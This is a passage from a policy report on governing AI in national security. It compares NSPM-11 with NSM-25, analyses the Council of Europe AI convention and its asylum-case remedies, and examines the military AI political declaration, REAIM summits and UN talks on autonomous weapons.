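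EPIC also objected that the new memorandum provides no framework to replace the old one. Trump did order a policy, due by 3 September 2026, on governing AI in national security systems. It was to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, so it could restore some of the lost checks. He did not require its publication, whereas Biden had wanted his framework public as far as possible. Trump also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

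NSPM-11 changed the purpose of working with allies. Biden wanted to agree with them on rules for everyone's AI, including America's. Under NSPM-11, intelligence agencies are to study foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness, and the State Department is to write a strategy for engaging allies and sharing those findings with them "as appropriate". The threats may include foreign "AI governance and policies". The White House named no countries, but European regulation could fit that description, and the commerce secretary had already told the renamed US institute to guard against burdensome foreign rules. The strategy might therefore involve allies whose own policies US agencies are studying as threats.

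### Why the treaties still apply

Trump could not end the United States' obligations under international law by cancelling Biden's instruction to follow it. The United States ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1955 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. It can leave the Geneva Conventions only by giving formal notice, which takes effect after a year, or later if it is at war. The Covenant has no provision for withdrawal. A memorandum to American officials does not count as formal notice to other states, and under international law a government cannot use its internal rules to justify breaking a treaty.

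The Constitution makes ratified treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes. NSPM-11 requires compliance with applicable law both in its passage on assuring AI systems and in its general provisions, and that phrase is most naturally read to include treaties in force. A commander who relies on an AI estimate of civilian casualties still has the same duty to avoid excessive harm.

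These duties have limits that neither president changed. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the main articles would not be enforceable in its courts without further legislation. It has also long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its territory, a view that the UN Human Rights Committee rejects. Biden told agencies to respect their "obligations", but this did not resolve that dispute.

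The repeal therefore changed the government's procedures much more than its legal duties. The change probably matters least for humanitarian law, because armed forces employ lawyers who advise on it. Human rights law is easier to overlook in an agency that seldom deals with it, and section 4.2(b) at least drew officials' attention to it. The biggest practical loss is the framework, because a general duty not to discriminate is much harder to apply to software if nobody has to measure whether it discriminates.

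### The case for NSPM-11

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left troops dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The first charge may refer to duties such as promoting "equity and inclusion" in how agencies governed AI, though the fact sheet gives no examples. The second is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, in which Biden asked for purchasing rules that would give the government a wide range of systems from a competitive market. NSM-25 did not prevent adoption either. The same fact sheet praises agreements made in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, to put the products of eight AI companies on the Pentagon's classified networks.

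A better argument concerns who controls AI in a war. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. Unless they grant a temporary exception, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The background was a dispute with Anthropic, which in February 2026 insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Klare reported in September that the case was in federal court.

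The government has a point, because soldiers need equipment that works when they need it, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But the UN Guiding Principles expect companies to respect human rights even where national law demands less, and a supplier that writes such limits into its contracts is roughly meeting that expectation. If the government drops suppliers for setting limits, it needs reliable limits of its own. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum's approach but thinks it leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful.

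His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policies themselves. Both presidents wanted faster adoption, tested systems and a human chain of command accountable for their use. Klare even considers NSPM-11 more cautious than Trump's earlier orders, because it requires rigorous testing and bans unlawful surveillance. Both judgements are fair about how American agencies manage AI internally, but they fit the international part of NSM-25 much less well, since almost none of it survived.

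Horowitz worried mainly about trust, because rules that rely on commanders and agency heads to hold themselves accountable work only if those people accept outside checks. Democrats in Congress were also concerned. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on gaps in the safeguards, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation, including its accountability rules and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum, as the repeal of NSM-25 suggests. But his proposals mostly aim to protect Americans and make systems reliable, and they would not restore Biden's instruction to follow human rights law or Biden's plan to agree on rules with allies.

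## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights

Governments have negotiated a treaty through the Council of Europe, a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They opened it for signature seven weeks before President Biden issued NSM-25. A treaty is harder to undo than Biden's instruction on human rights law, which President Trump could withdraw with one sentence in a memorandum. The convention also covers much of what the summit declarations left out, including people's right to learn enough about an AI system to challenge a decision. But in December 2026 it was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications and had one.

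### How the text came about

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though its 46 members now include all 27 EU countries, as well as Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its members have agreed more than 200 treaties and related texts, according to Europewatchdog's *Council of Europe Treaties*. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

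Countries outside Europe can join some of these treaties. The Cybercrime Convention of 2001 has more than 70 parties, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and the organisation wanted a treaty on AI to have similar reach. In December 2021, a preparatory committee finished a paper on what a treaty might contain. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a binding text that was also "conducive to innovation". Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who is now helping to prepare the Geneva summit, chaired the negotiations.

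The explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. All eleven were formally observers but helped draft the text. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry were also observers. The negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, took account of the Hiroshima code and drew on the Bletchley Declaration.

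Some of the hardest questions were still open in the draft of 18 December 2023, which contained alternative wordings in brackets after the second of three readings. The committee finished in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly published the draft on which it was asked for an opinion (PACE, 2024). The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May. The first ten parties signed it at a ministerial conference in Vilnius on 5 September: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU (Eunews, 2024).

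### Public authorities must comply, and companies depend on the state

The Convention covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3). The lifecycle runs from design and data collection through testing and use to retirement. The Convention sets no threshold of computing power, so it applies to a simple scoring program as well as to a frontier model. It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

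Public authorities have the clearest duties. A state that joins must apply the treaty to AI activities by its own authorities, from ministries to town councils, and by private firms acting on their behalf. According to the explanatory report, this covers contractors and public procurement, so the treaty still applies when an agency buys its software.

For all other private activity, each state must "address risks and impacts" from companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to companies as well or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, these may include administrative and voluntary measures. A state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

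The Dutch Treaty Database lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying any. If a private bank used AI to decide who got a loan, a Norwegian customer could expect the treaty's rules on information and complaints to cover the bank, while a Ukrainian customer would depend on whatever measures the government picked. If a public authority made a similar decision, both countries would have the same treaty duties.

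A state can choose its method, but it would breach the treaty if it did nothing about companies. Such a breach would be hard to establish, because a government could cite an industry code as its measure. In February 2026 Swiss officials and their advisers discussed industry pledges, codes of ethics and technical standards as ways to implement the treaty, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Switzerland is also preparing legislation, so these measures would supplement law there, but another government could rely on them almost entirely.

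### Defence is outside, and national security is optional

The negotiators treated the military and the security services differently. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty entirely. The negotiators copied this wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence. International humanitarian law still applies to military AI, but the treaty adds nothing to it.

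Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption rests on the understanding that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to watch journalists would therefore still have to justify the interference with their privacy under other treaties, but it would not have to provide the information, risk assessment or complaint procedure required by this treaty.

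The explanatory report interprets the exception narrowly, saying that it applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. Under this reading, the treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when the authorities use them for civilian purposes. These limits are sensible, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and the treaty appoints nobody to decide whether a government has called something national security in good faith.

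### Principles, remedies and risk assessment

Most of the obligations require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws already achieve the result need not pass new ones. The Council of Europe explains that the treaty is meant only to make existing human rights effective where AI is involved, not to create new ones. Articles 7 to 13 set out general principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. These principles are broad enough that most democracies could claim to follow them already.

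The articles on remedies are more specific. Article 14 addresses a practical problem that the explanatory report describes plainly, which is that people may never find out that an AI system has affected their rights, or may lack the information to do anything about it. A state has to make sure that:

- someone documents AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and how they are used;
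- authorised bodies receive that information and, "where appropriate and applicable", so do the people affected;
- the information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed";
- they can complain to a competent authority.

The article's first paragraph requires a state to provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them, and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. The first qualification weakens the duty less than it appears to, because the main human rights treaties already require an effective remedy for violations. The words "significantly" and "substantially" create more uncertainty, because each state may define them for itself, as long as its definitions are consistent with human rights law.

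Article 15 also requires that people have effective procedural safeguards, in line with national and international law, when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. The explanatory report gives the example of human review, before or after the decision, by someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. States must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

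Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and how likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before first use and after major changes, and should consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Network members included similar advice in their joint statement on risk in San Francisco, but they remained free not to follow it.

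The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Article 16(4) requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could carry out that assessment, find no incompatible uses and still comply.

### The HUDERIA method

Article 16 contains criteria for an assessment but no procedure. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a procedure called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment) on 28 November 2024, a week after the San Francisco meeting. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London helped to develop it. HUDERIA is guidance, so a state may adapt it or use another method that satisfies the treaty.

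An agency that followed HUDERIA for its asylum software would go through four stages and then repeat them as conditions changed.

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The agency describes what the software does, where its data come from and who will use it. It looks for risk factors in the setting, the design and the deployment, and lists the rights that the software could affect. If the risks are negligible, it can stop here. Software that influences whether someone returns to a country where they may face persecution would certainly go on to the next stage.
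2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The agency identifies the people affected and asks for their views. These might include refugees, interpreters and lawyers. An interpreter who speaks the regional dialect could point out at once that the translation tool confuses two of its verb tenses.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The agency estimates how likely each harm is and how severe. Severity has three parts: how grave the harm is for each person, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can reverse it. A wrongful refusal may affect few people, but if it leads to torture, nobody can put it right.
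4. **Mitigation plan.** The agency first tries to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and provides redress for what remains. It might stop scoring interviews in that dialect, use human interpreters, or abandon the software.

HUDERIA starts with a use of AI and the people exposed to it, whereas the safety institutes usually start with a model and test what it can do. HUDERIA can therefore find a fault that arises from the combination of an ordinary translation tool, an ordinary scoring program and an overworked caseworker. Its weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the system usually does the assessment and has an interest in finding the risks manageable. An assessor can also fill in every stage with reassuring prose. Independent review would help, but the explanatory report mentions giving auditors access to systems only as something that testing "may include".

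### What an asylum claimant could demand

The treaty fits the asylum example better than any other text in this series. Its explanatory report lists asylum procedures among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. Suppose the treaty is in force, the applicant's host country has joined it, and the border agency refuses the claim after its software gives the applicant a low credibility score.

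| What the claimant could ask for | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information about the software and its use to contest the refusal | Article 14(2)(a) and (b) | The score must have "substantially informed" the decision |
| A complaint to a competent authority | Article 14(2)(c) | The state chooses the authority |
| Review by a qualified person who can overrule the software | Article 15(1) | The explanatory report gives this as an example of a safeguard, and the article does not mention it |
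| Notice of an automated interviewer or chatbot | Article 15(2) | Does not cover a score produced behind the scenes |
| An assessment of the risk to speakers of the dialect | Article 16 | The duty is owed by the state in general, and the claimant has no separate right to see the result |

The provision in the first row fills much of the gap that the general human rights treaties leave on disclosure. To be useful, the information would have to include the score and the main factors behind it. The explanatory report mentions immigration and border services among the areas where explanations are crucial, and it suggests a list of factors as one form of explanation. With that list, a lawyer could see that the software had penalised contradictions in the transcript and could ask a dialect speaker to check the translation.

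The agency would probably reply that its caseworkers make the decisions and that the score is only one piece of evidence. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how the country defines "substantially informed". It should fail if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score. The claimant may need the agency's statistics to prove that they do, and the agency may be reluctant to hand them over. A good national law would presume that a score influenced the decision whenever the caseworker saw it before deciding.

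The agency might also invoke national security. That could be legitimate for a system that checks applicants against intelligence on terrorism, but a general credibility score for every applicant is ordinary administration. Under the explanatory report, states may also take account of the "specificities" of migration, border control and asylum when they choose their measures. A government could use that phrase to justify giving asylum seekers less detailed explanations than mortgage applicants get, even though asylum seekers have more to lose.

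If the agency removed its caseworkers and let the software decide, the claimant could easily show that AI had determined the outcome. But the treaty would not forbid the arrangement outright, because the explanatory report allows human review after a decision as well as before it. The American framework of October 2024 was stricter on this point, but the treaty is much stronger on notice and complaints.

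In many countries the claimant could not rely on the treaty alone in court. *No Swiss AI Act*, by the law firm Bär & Karrer, explains that the treaty is not self-executing in Switzerland, so it creates no claims for private parties until parliament writes its rules into Swiss law. The treaty also has no international complaint procedure for individuals. A claimant in a Council of Europe state could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but would have to argue under the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance that deportation would expose them to torture. The AI treaty might then be evidence of what a careful state does.

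### Who checks that states comply

Supervision would mostly be national. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more bodies that oversee compliance independently and impartially, with enough powers, expertise and money. States can give the job to an existing data protection authority or human rights commission. Under the explanatory report, oversight could also sit inside a government body, provided it is sufficiently separate from those it supervises. A unit in the same ministry as an asylum agency would be a poor choice to oversee that agency.

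The parties would meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each would have to report on how it applied the treaty to public authorities and to companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The conference could discuss problems, interpret terms and recommend changes, but its recommendations would not be binding. It could also help to settle disputes if the states involved agreed. The treaty would give no court jurisdiction and impose no penalties.

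This is weak compared with the European Convention on Human Rights but common for a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements. The reports may be the most useful part. A government that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies would have to tell the other parties what those measures were, and campaigners could compare its answer with Norway's.

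A party could easily leave the treaty by notifying the Secretary General, and its withdrawal would take effect on the first day of the month after three months had passed. Opting out of parts of the treaty is more restricted. The only reservation allowed is for federal states, which may limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between the central government and their states or provinces. The central government remains bound in full. If the United States ratified with that reservation, a federal immigration agency would be covered, but a state's welfare office might not be.

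### One ratification out of five

The treaty had 21 signatories in late 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The last is the EU, the only signatory to have ratified the treaty.

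Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

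None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, because the EU joined on their behalf. That leaves 19 Council of Europe members, and the three required will most likely come from the 15 that have signed. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a Dutch government log of changes to the treaty's status, lists slow but continuing signatures: Uruguay in September 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina in December, Armenia in January 2026, North Macedonia in May and Albania in June.

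Switzerland will probably not be among the first five countries to ratify the treaty. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it wants to change Swiss law first. The planned act covers transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. BAKOM, the communications office, expects the public consultation in spring 2027, and Parliament will have to debate the act after that. Countries that prepare their laws before they ratify are taking the treaty seriously, but they also delay the treaty for everyone.

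The delay is not unusual. The Cybercrime Convention had the same threshold of five ratifications, including three members, and took two years and seven months to enter into force. The organisation's first data protection treaty, opened in January 1981, took more than four years. Both later attracted dozens of parties. But AI has changed much more since September 2024 than computer crime did in the Cybercrime Convention's first two years. Claimants cannot use the AI treaty until it is in force. Under general treaty law, signatories should meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose, but they do not have to carry out its provisions.

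### The European Union, Britain and the United States

The EU has gone furthest toward joining the treaty. The European Commission (2025) proposed that it join, and on 11 March 2026 the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Under the draft decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU will implement the treaty only through EU legislation, chiefly the AI Act.

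Joining therefore required little change from the EU, since it had already passed the law it relies on, the AI Act. The Act classes software that helps officials examine asylum applications as high-risk, and so requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. If the EU later weakened the Act, it would still owe the treaty's other parties the minimum in Chapters II to VI. The EU can amend the Act by itself, but it would need the other parties' agreement to change those chapters.

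Britain signed on the first day. The Law Gazette reported that, according to the Ministry of Justice, existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" once the treaty took effect in the country. The ministry gave the example of better protection under the Online Safety Act against AI that uses biased data. More than two years after signing, Britain had not ratified the treaty or declared how it would treat companies. In December 2025 the new chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Mario Hernández Ramos, spoke at a conference in the British parliament about how parliaments could promote ratification (Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London* (2025)). In June 2026, during a House of Lords exchange on AI governance, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers when they intended to ratify. He also asked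 whether it was time to support binding obligations in place of voluntary commitments that he thought had failed.

Britain has good reasons to ratify quickly. As a Council of Europe member, it would count towards the three member states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. It already has data protection and equality laws and a strong court system, and its ratification would carry more political weight than a very small state's. Its hesitation is consistent with its record on AI legislation, which ministers have repeatedly promised but not yet introduced.

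The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it. The Trump administration does not appear to have announced a position on it or withdrawn the signature, but its rejection of global AI governance and its repeal of NSM-25 are poor signs for ratification. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the United States to leave the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Ratification would also normally need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and is very unlikely before 2029.

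### The dispute over companies and national security

The two concessions on scope drew most of the criticism. In early 2024 dozens of civil society organisations asked the negotiators to cover companies and public authorities equally and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. Companies build most AI systems and make many of the decisions about people's jobs, credit and housing, so a human rights treaty that makes covering them optional could miss much of the harm. When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Reuters that its principles were too broad and had too many caveats to be reliably enforceable. She also objected to the weaker scrutiny of companies and to the exemption for national security.

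The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, was part of the EU's delegation but criticized the draft in a statement in March 2024, before the last round of talks. It warned that the draft was so general and so largely declaratory that countries would apply it differently. It also wanted the treaty to cover companies fully and clearly prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI, but the final text does neither.

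The case for the concessions was that important countries would otherwise have stayed out. Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reported during the talks that the United States wanted the treaty to bind only public authorities unless a state chose to include companies, and that Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan were sympathetic. Congress had passed no general law on AI in private business, and American policy relied on voluntary commitments. A treaty that required such a law would have had little chance in Washington. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar, also links the different treatment of public and private actors to the context of the negotiations.

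The final wording is a compromise between a treaty for governments only and one that covers companies in full. States must take some action on companies, declare their approach and report on it. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expected states that chose the lighter option to develop their approach over time. The federal reservation was also meant to help with "enabling the largest possible number of States" to join. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) supported the treaty but urged member states to declare that they would apply it to companies in full.

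None of the five non-European signatories has ratified the treaty, and the one party that has ratified it chose to cover companies anyway, so the concessions have so far led to signatures but no ratifications. If the United States never joins, Europeans will have accepted a weaker text for its sake and received nothing in return. The concessions could still prove worthwhile if Canada and Japan ratify. Both have large AI industries and signed in February 2025, and neither would have found it easy to accept European rules for companies as a condition of joining.

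The option on companies is the easier of the two concessions to defend. A state can upgrade its declaration at any time without amending the treaty, and Norway and the EU have shown that governments will choose the full version. Some flexibility was also reasonable while most countries had no AI law and did not know which rules would work.

The exemption for national security is harder to justify. The European Convention on Human Rights already allows a government to restrict privacy to protect national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary, and a court can check whether it meets those conditions. The negotiators could similarly have let states withhold sensitive details from the people affected while still requiring them to assess the risks and submit to independent oversight. Defenders can point out that existing duties continue to apply, as Article 3(2) states.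 But the exemption removes documentation and oversight, which people under secret surveillance need most because they are the least able to discover a violation for themselves.

The EU was badly placed to insist on more, since its member states keep responsibility for their own national security and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. The checks that President Trump rescinded in June 2026 applied to national security systems, so the treaty would not have obliged the United States to keep them even if it had ratified. Article 3(2) lets governments apply the treaty to their security services voluntarily, but none of the three declarations made by late 2026 does so.

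## The political declaration on military AI

The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence, and the leaders at the main AI summits said almost nothing about armies. Governments have mostly dealt with military AI separately. One result is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Governments that endorse it accept ten measures for developing and using AI in their armed forces. They affirm that military AI must comply with international law, particularly humanitarian law, but the declaration does not mention human rights and creates no legal duties.

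### Who endorsed it, and whether Washington still promotes it

Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The total soon reached 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and the White House put it at 56 on 24 October 2024. It has probably changed little since, because the Trump administration does not seem to have sought more endorsers.

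The endorsers include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and every EU country, many of which are among America's closest military partners. When there were 53 endorsers, TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* listed Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that had not endorsed the declaration. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the effort but called the group "a hodgepodge of nations". He said the countries whose military AI should cause the most worry had not joined.

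The United States appears to have stopped promoting the declaration, though there is no sign that it has withdrawn its endorsement. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn) describes the work of helping endorsers put the measures into practice as something "previously done". President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 said that "too many" international efforts had favoured "burdensome" regulations (quoted in Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). A president can let a political declaration lapse without repealing it by no longer holding meetings about it.

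### The ten measures

The measures, lettered A to J, ask states to:

- **A.** Have their armed forces adopt the principles.
- **B.** Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI within international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians better.
- **C.** Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons.
- **D.** Minimise unintended bias.
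- **E.** Make sure that staff take appropriate care.
- **F.** Develop systems in a way that their own defence personnel can understand and audit.
- **G.** Train users to know a system's limits and not to trust it too readily.
- **H.** Give each system explicit, well-defined uses.
- **I.** Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning.
- **J.** Build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

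Steene and Jenks (2023) explain what the drafters meant in a detailed commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. Its measures apply to weapons and to software for intelligence, decision support and even payroll. This breadth is its main strength, since armies use AI far more for these other purposes than in fully autonomous weapons. Endorsing states also promise to implement the measures and publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, but nobody checks whether they keep these promises.

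### Software that proposes targets

Suppose an army has software that combines drone video, phone records and informants' reports to list buildings that enemy fighters may be using. An officer approves or rejects each building as a target, and a drone crew attacks the approved targets. Humanitarian law applies to each attack, whatever produced the list.

An army must first distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Software used for this might correctly label 95% of military buildings and 95% of civilian buildings in tests. In a town of 2,000 buildings, 20 of them military, it would then list as targets about 19 of the military buildings and 99 of the 1,980 civilian ones. More than four in five of the listed buildings would be civilian, although the developer could truthfully call the software 95% accurate.

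Measures H and I address this problem. A state that follows them defines where and for what purpose its army will use the software, and tests it under those conditions. Measure D also helps, because software trained mostly on data from one region may mistake another region's funerals or markets for gatherings of fighters. But neither the declaration nor humanitarian law sets a maximum error rate, so someone still has to decide when the software is accurate enough to use.

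Next, the army must take all feasible precautions, which include checking that a target is military. In this example the check depends on the officer. Steene and Jenks describe "automation bias", the tendency to agree with a machine without thinking, which measure G is meant to counter through training. Training won't help much if the officer has one minute per building and no other source of information. The declaration requires neither a minimum time nor a second source. The legal duty is stricter here, because an army that didn't give the officer more time or information when it could have has probably not done everything feasible.

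The duty of precaution also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under Measure J, states should be able to deactivate a faulty system, which supports this duty. But switching off the software only stops new proposals, so the army would also have to recheck the buildings the officer had already approved, a step the measure doesn't mention.

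Proportionality, the ban on attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, is the hardest rule to apply through software. A program may estimate how many people are inside a building, and tests under measure I can show how inaccurate such estimates tend to be. But the military advantage depends on the commander's plans, and no measure covers how to weigh it against harm to the people inside, though measure G comes closest by calling for "context-informed judgments".

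Measure B could have the most effect before the software is used. The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Measure B covers software that only proposes targets, even if an army argues that such software is not a weapon and needs no review. But legal reviews are only an example of an appropriate step (Steene and Jenks also mention training and procedures for reporting violations), so a state could endorse the declaration without reviewing the software.

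If the army bombs a family home by mistake, the survivors gain little from the declaration. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment audit a system. The survivors would find it as hard to prove their case as the asylum applicant would, and they would be less likely to find a court that would hear them.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

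Humanitarian law can hold commanders responsible for violations they should have prevented, but it doesn't specify which officials must approve a new system. Measure C adds a rule on this, though it covers development and deployment but not use. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an example of good practice. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

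In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update this directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also told the military to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 allows a classified annex, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge what has changed in human oversight.

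The Pentagon has good reason to update the directive, because AI has advanced a great deal since the last revision in January 2023. But if it weakens the senior reviews to speed up adoption, the United States will be abandoning the practice that its officials held up as a model for measure C.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The United States launched its declaration during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but the REAIM summits are a separate series that the Netherlands started. Each summit has ended with its own non-binding text.

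| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Accounts of China's position differ. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story, does not count China among the endorsers of either earlier text, but China did endorse the first.

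The texts became more specific over time. In The Hague, governments committed to using military AI in line with "international legal obligations" and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit* lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the text's supporters. Ukraine is fighting a war with drones and evidently did not think the principles would hold it back.

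Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that the more concrete policies made some governments uncomfortable. Dawn reported that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and Europe had also made countries hesitant to sign any joint text. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst named Jin, who thinks the United States wants to avoid explicit obligations and prefers rules made among its allies, while China distrusts vague terms such as "responsible use".

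The change of administration explains the American refusal better than the content of the principles does, and it shows how much a voluntary text depends on who is in office. The United States had itself written measures on testing, training and command into the Political Declaration three years earlier.

Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers that built REAIM to continue it whether or not the United States and China take part, and to take over the practical training once done under the Political Declaration. Armies adopting AI need this training, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain can provide some of it, but they know less than the Pentagon about how the most advanced systems behave in military use.

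### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Only the United Nations talks in Geneva might lead to a treaty, and they cover much less than the declaration does. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, a framework treaty whose 128 parties add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. They adopted the most recent protocol in 2003. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade, and have done so in a group of governmental experts since 2017.

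The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under that description, the talks don't cover the software in the example, because an officer approves each target and a crew carries out the attack. They would cover the system if the army removed the officer and the crew.

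Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how far the experts had got by the end of 2025. They agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support was growing for a system with two tiers, which would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. But the experts still disagreed about three apparently technical points that would determine how much a treaty covers:

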